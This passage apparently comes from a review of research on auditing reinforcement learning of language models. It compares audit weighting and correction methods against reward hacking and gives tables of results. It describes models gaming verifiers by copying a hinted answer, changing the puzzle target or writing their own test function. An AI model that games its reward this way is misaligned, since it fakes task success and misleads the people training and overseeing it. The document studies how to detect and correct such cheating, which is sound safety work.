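With λ = 1, which gives the doubly robust reward, correct answers become more common, but errors also increase slightly. With λ = 10, errors fall quickly, but some correct answers are lost too. Projection prevents this loss by raising the verifier's own reward, in this case from 1 to 6. However, the projected rewards no longer average to the true verdicts, as the doubly robust reward was designed to do.

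Moya and colleagues prove that a strong enough projected correction makes errors rarer and correct answers more common. They also bound q(t), the share of accepted answers that are errors after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here D is a limit on how strongly the verifier's rewards push towards errors, and κ measures how effective the correction remains after projection. The initial errors fade, but the bound allows some errors to persist as long as the rewards keep pushing towards them. The proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every error the model makes.

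### The digit task

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives the model six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. If the rule turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, the input 112122 becomes 212112211212. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint, a suggested answer that ends in the right pair but has a mistake somewhere before it, so the model can earn full reward by copying the hint.

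The team first taught the model to solve the task properly, then to copy the hint as well. In the main setting, the training data for the last stage before reinforcement learning was 30 percent correct solutions, 30 percent copied hints and 40 percent answers with a wrong final digit. The resulting model answered 30.5 percent of test prompts correctly and made accepted errors on 39.1 percent.

Each reinforcement learning run had 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, or 320 answers in total. The team ran every method five times from the same starting model and tested the trained models on 32 new prompts, with four answers per prompt. The table gives the averages.

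| Method | Audit rate | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | – | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
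| GRPO with projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Under GRPO alone, the share of accepted answers rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent. A team that watched only the reward would have thought the training had succeeded, even though the model had almost stopped solving the task. With a 25 percent audit rate, projected correction used an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 292.6 under full auditing, and kept about 97 percent of the gain in correctness. In a second starting mixture with fewer rejected answers, correctness again fell under GRPO alone, from 31.2 to 0.5 percent, and rose to 98.1 percent with projected correction and full auditing.

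Projection made no clear difference to the final results but did speed up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, the model answered 85.0 percent of a separate set of prompts correctly with projection and 65.6 percent without it. By then, the share of accepted answers in four of the five runs without projection had dropped below its starting level, much as in the example with λ = 10, before it recovered.

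### Why 72 audits were enough

The errors were very easy to find. The first batch of 16 answers contained about six accepted errors, so an audit rate of 25 percent gave a roughly 80 percent chance of auditing at least one. With a 1 percent audit rate, the chance would have been about 6 percent, and a whole run would have had around three audits. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would probably not have appeared in a run at all.

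The errors also had one main cause, so each audit that caught a copied hint provided evidence against copying in general. The model had already learned the proper method, and the audits only had to get it to use that method instead of copying, which should take far fewer verdicts than teaching it something new. The auditor was a program that had the right answer, so its verdicts were exact, unlike an expert's.

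The frequency of errors at the start may even determine whether training goes wrong. In a simpler simulation with exact gradients, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. At 30 percent, it rose and then fell, and at 10 percent, it kept rising without any audits. The language model started with errors in 56 percent of its accepted answers.

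The experiment also doesn't test the weight of 1/ρ. Before applying the correction, the program rescaled it to the length of the optimizer's own step, or to a fixed minimum if that step was very short. Every audited error in a run had the same weight, so 1/ρ changed only the correction's length, and after rescaling the updates were the same as with a weight of 1. The rescaling cancelled the weight for the same reason that GRPO's division cancels audit weights, so the applied update was not the unbiased one from the proof.

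A single audited error triggered a full-length correction, at least as large as the step from the verifier's rewards. Once the verifier accepted every answer in a batch, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, so the whole update came from the audits. The results are good evidence that a sample of audited errors can point training in the right direction, but they provide little evidence about whether inverse weighting gives the corrections the right size.

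### What the noise costs

Li and colleagues tested the weight in the number puzzle where a model can cheat by changing the target. They compared several ways of auditing 28 percent of the answers that pass the routine check. One method selects random answers and weights the correction to each reward, as described earlier. Another, which Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed, selects random groups. The program computes an audited group's GRPO advantages with and without the audit results, divides the difference by the audit rate and adds the result to the advantages computed without the audit. This keeps GRPO's division without cancelling the weight.

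The team's own method audits whole groups without weighting, starting with those in which the fewest answers pass, because GRPO reinforces a cheat most strongly when few other answers in its group pass. The table gives results from one run of each method, averaged over the last 10 of 40 steps. About a quarter of the answers were cheats at the start.

| Method | Cheating | Correct | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
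| Audit every passing answer | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |
| Targeted groups, no weight | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Random answers, weighted reward | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Random groups, weighted advantages | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Unprojected audit correction | 15.2% | 26.5% | 1,639 |
| Projected audit correction | 64.8% | 18.1% | 2,006 |

The projected correction did far worse here than on the digit task. The experiment isn't a clean replication, because the original version ruined the model within one step and Li and colleagues had to adapt the projection to the optimizer. But the result shows that success on the digit task doesn't automatically carry over. The method leaves the reward for cheating in place and relies on the correction to outweigh it.

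Both weighted methods nearly eliminated cheating but made the model worse at the puzzle. In three runs of each method, models trained with the targeted method solved new problems at a rate 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points higher than those trained with the weighted reward, and 8.0 to 11.5 points higher than those trained with the weighted advantages. In some of the weighted runs, the model's answers hit the length limit, but letting it finish them hardly changed the gap.

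For any given batch, the weighted advantages average exactly to those of a full audit, and models trained with full audits scored within about two points of the targeted method. The weighted method's loss of accuracy therefore came from the randomness of its estimates. In one run, the team audited groups with few passing answers more often and adjusted the weights to match, which recovered 6.8 points. But choosing those audit rates required a separate sample of 5,250 checked answers, more than three times the number of audits in the run itself.

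### Labels for a random fifth of the questions

Wang and colleagues, whose work on majority-vote labels came up earlier, call their approach reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). They obtained the true answers to 20 percent of the questions, chosen at random in one version and selected deliberately in another. The table shows average test scores on mathematics and on logic puzzles about who is lying.

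| Task and model size | No true labels | Random 20% | Selected 20% | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Logic, 1.7 billion | 3.6 | 6.4 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Logic, 4 billion | 26.3 | 29.6 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 9.4 | 10.5 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

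Random labels helped little or not at all, while selected labels came close to full supervision. Better selection explains only part of this difference, because the successful method, CARE, also filters the questions used for training. It uses one small network to predict whether the majority answer to each question is right, and keeps the questions where that answer seems reliable. For the rest, a second network predicts how much a true label would change the advantages. CARE requests labels for the questions with the largest predicted change and drops the others from training.

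The dropping seems to matter a lot. Another version used the true answers to find the questions where a label would change the advantages most, but kept the majority answers on all the others. On mathematics with the largest model, it scored 39.5, against 43.6 for CARE. Training on wrong majority answers makes the next round of majority answers worse.

The random version is therefore a poor test of spot-checking. At this audit rate, a doubly robust correction would multiply the change from majority-vote to true advantages by five. The random version omitted that weight, so about four fifths of the errors stayed uncorrected on average.

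### Lower audit rates

Li and colleagues combined random audits with inverse weights at a 10 percent audit rate, the lowest any of these teams used with that combination. They did a single run on programming problems, where a four-billion-parameter model could cheat by writing its own version of the test function. With weighted advantages on random groups, cheating fell from 24 percent of answers to 0.8 percent. The unweighted targeted method failed at the same audit rate, with cheating at 40 and 45 percent at the end of two runs. A much harsher penalty cut cheating under that method to 2 percent, but it climbed back to about 10 percent by the end of the run and reached 45 percent soon after training resumed.

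On the same problems, auditing a random third of passing answers with a fixed penalty and without inverse weights left the cheating rate at 46 to 56 percent, about the same as with no audits (53 percent). The audits reduced the average reward for cheating to about 1.5 (3.5 if missed, −2.5 if caught), but an honest failure earned only 0.5. The earlier experiment with rare, severe fines used audit rates as low as 2 percent, also without inverse weights, and did barely better than no audits.

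Other teams have trained successfully with few labels but use them differently. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 10 percent of the labels than with all of them. *TraPO* (2025) likewise combines a limited set of labelled questions with rewards for agreement among the model's own answers to the rest. In both, the labels come from questions with known answers and guide how the trainer treats the unlabelled ones.

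*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models, describes audits in full-scale training. The developers regularly inspect records of what the model did and use the cheating they find to repair the training tasks and restrict access to shortcuts. Separately, an automated grader sets the reward of any confirmed cheat to zero before the program computes the group's mean and spread. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent throughout. These audits improve training mainly by removing opportunities to cheat, so they need no inverse weights, and developers can use one discovered cheat to fix a task for every later attempt.
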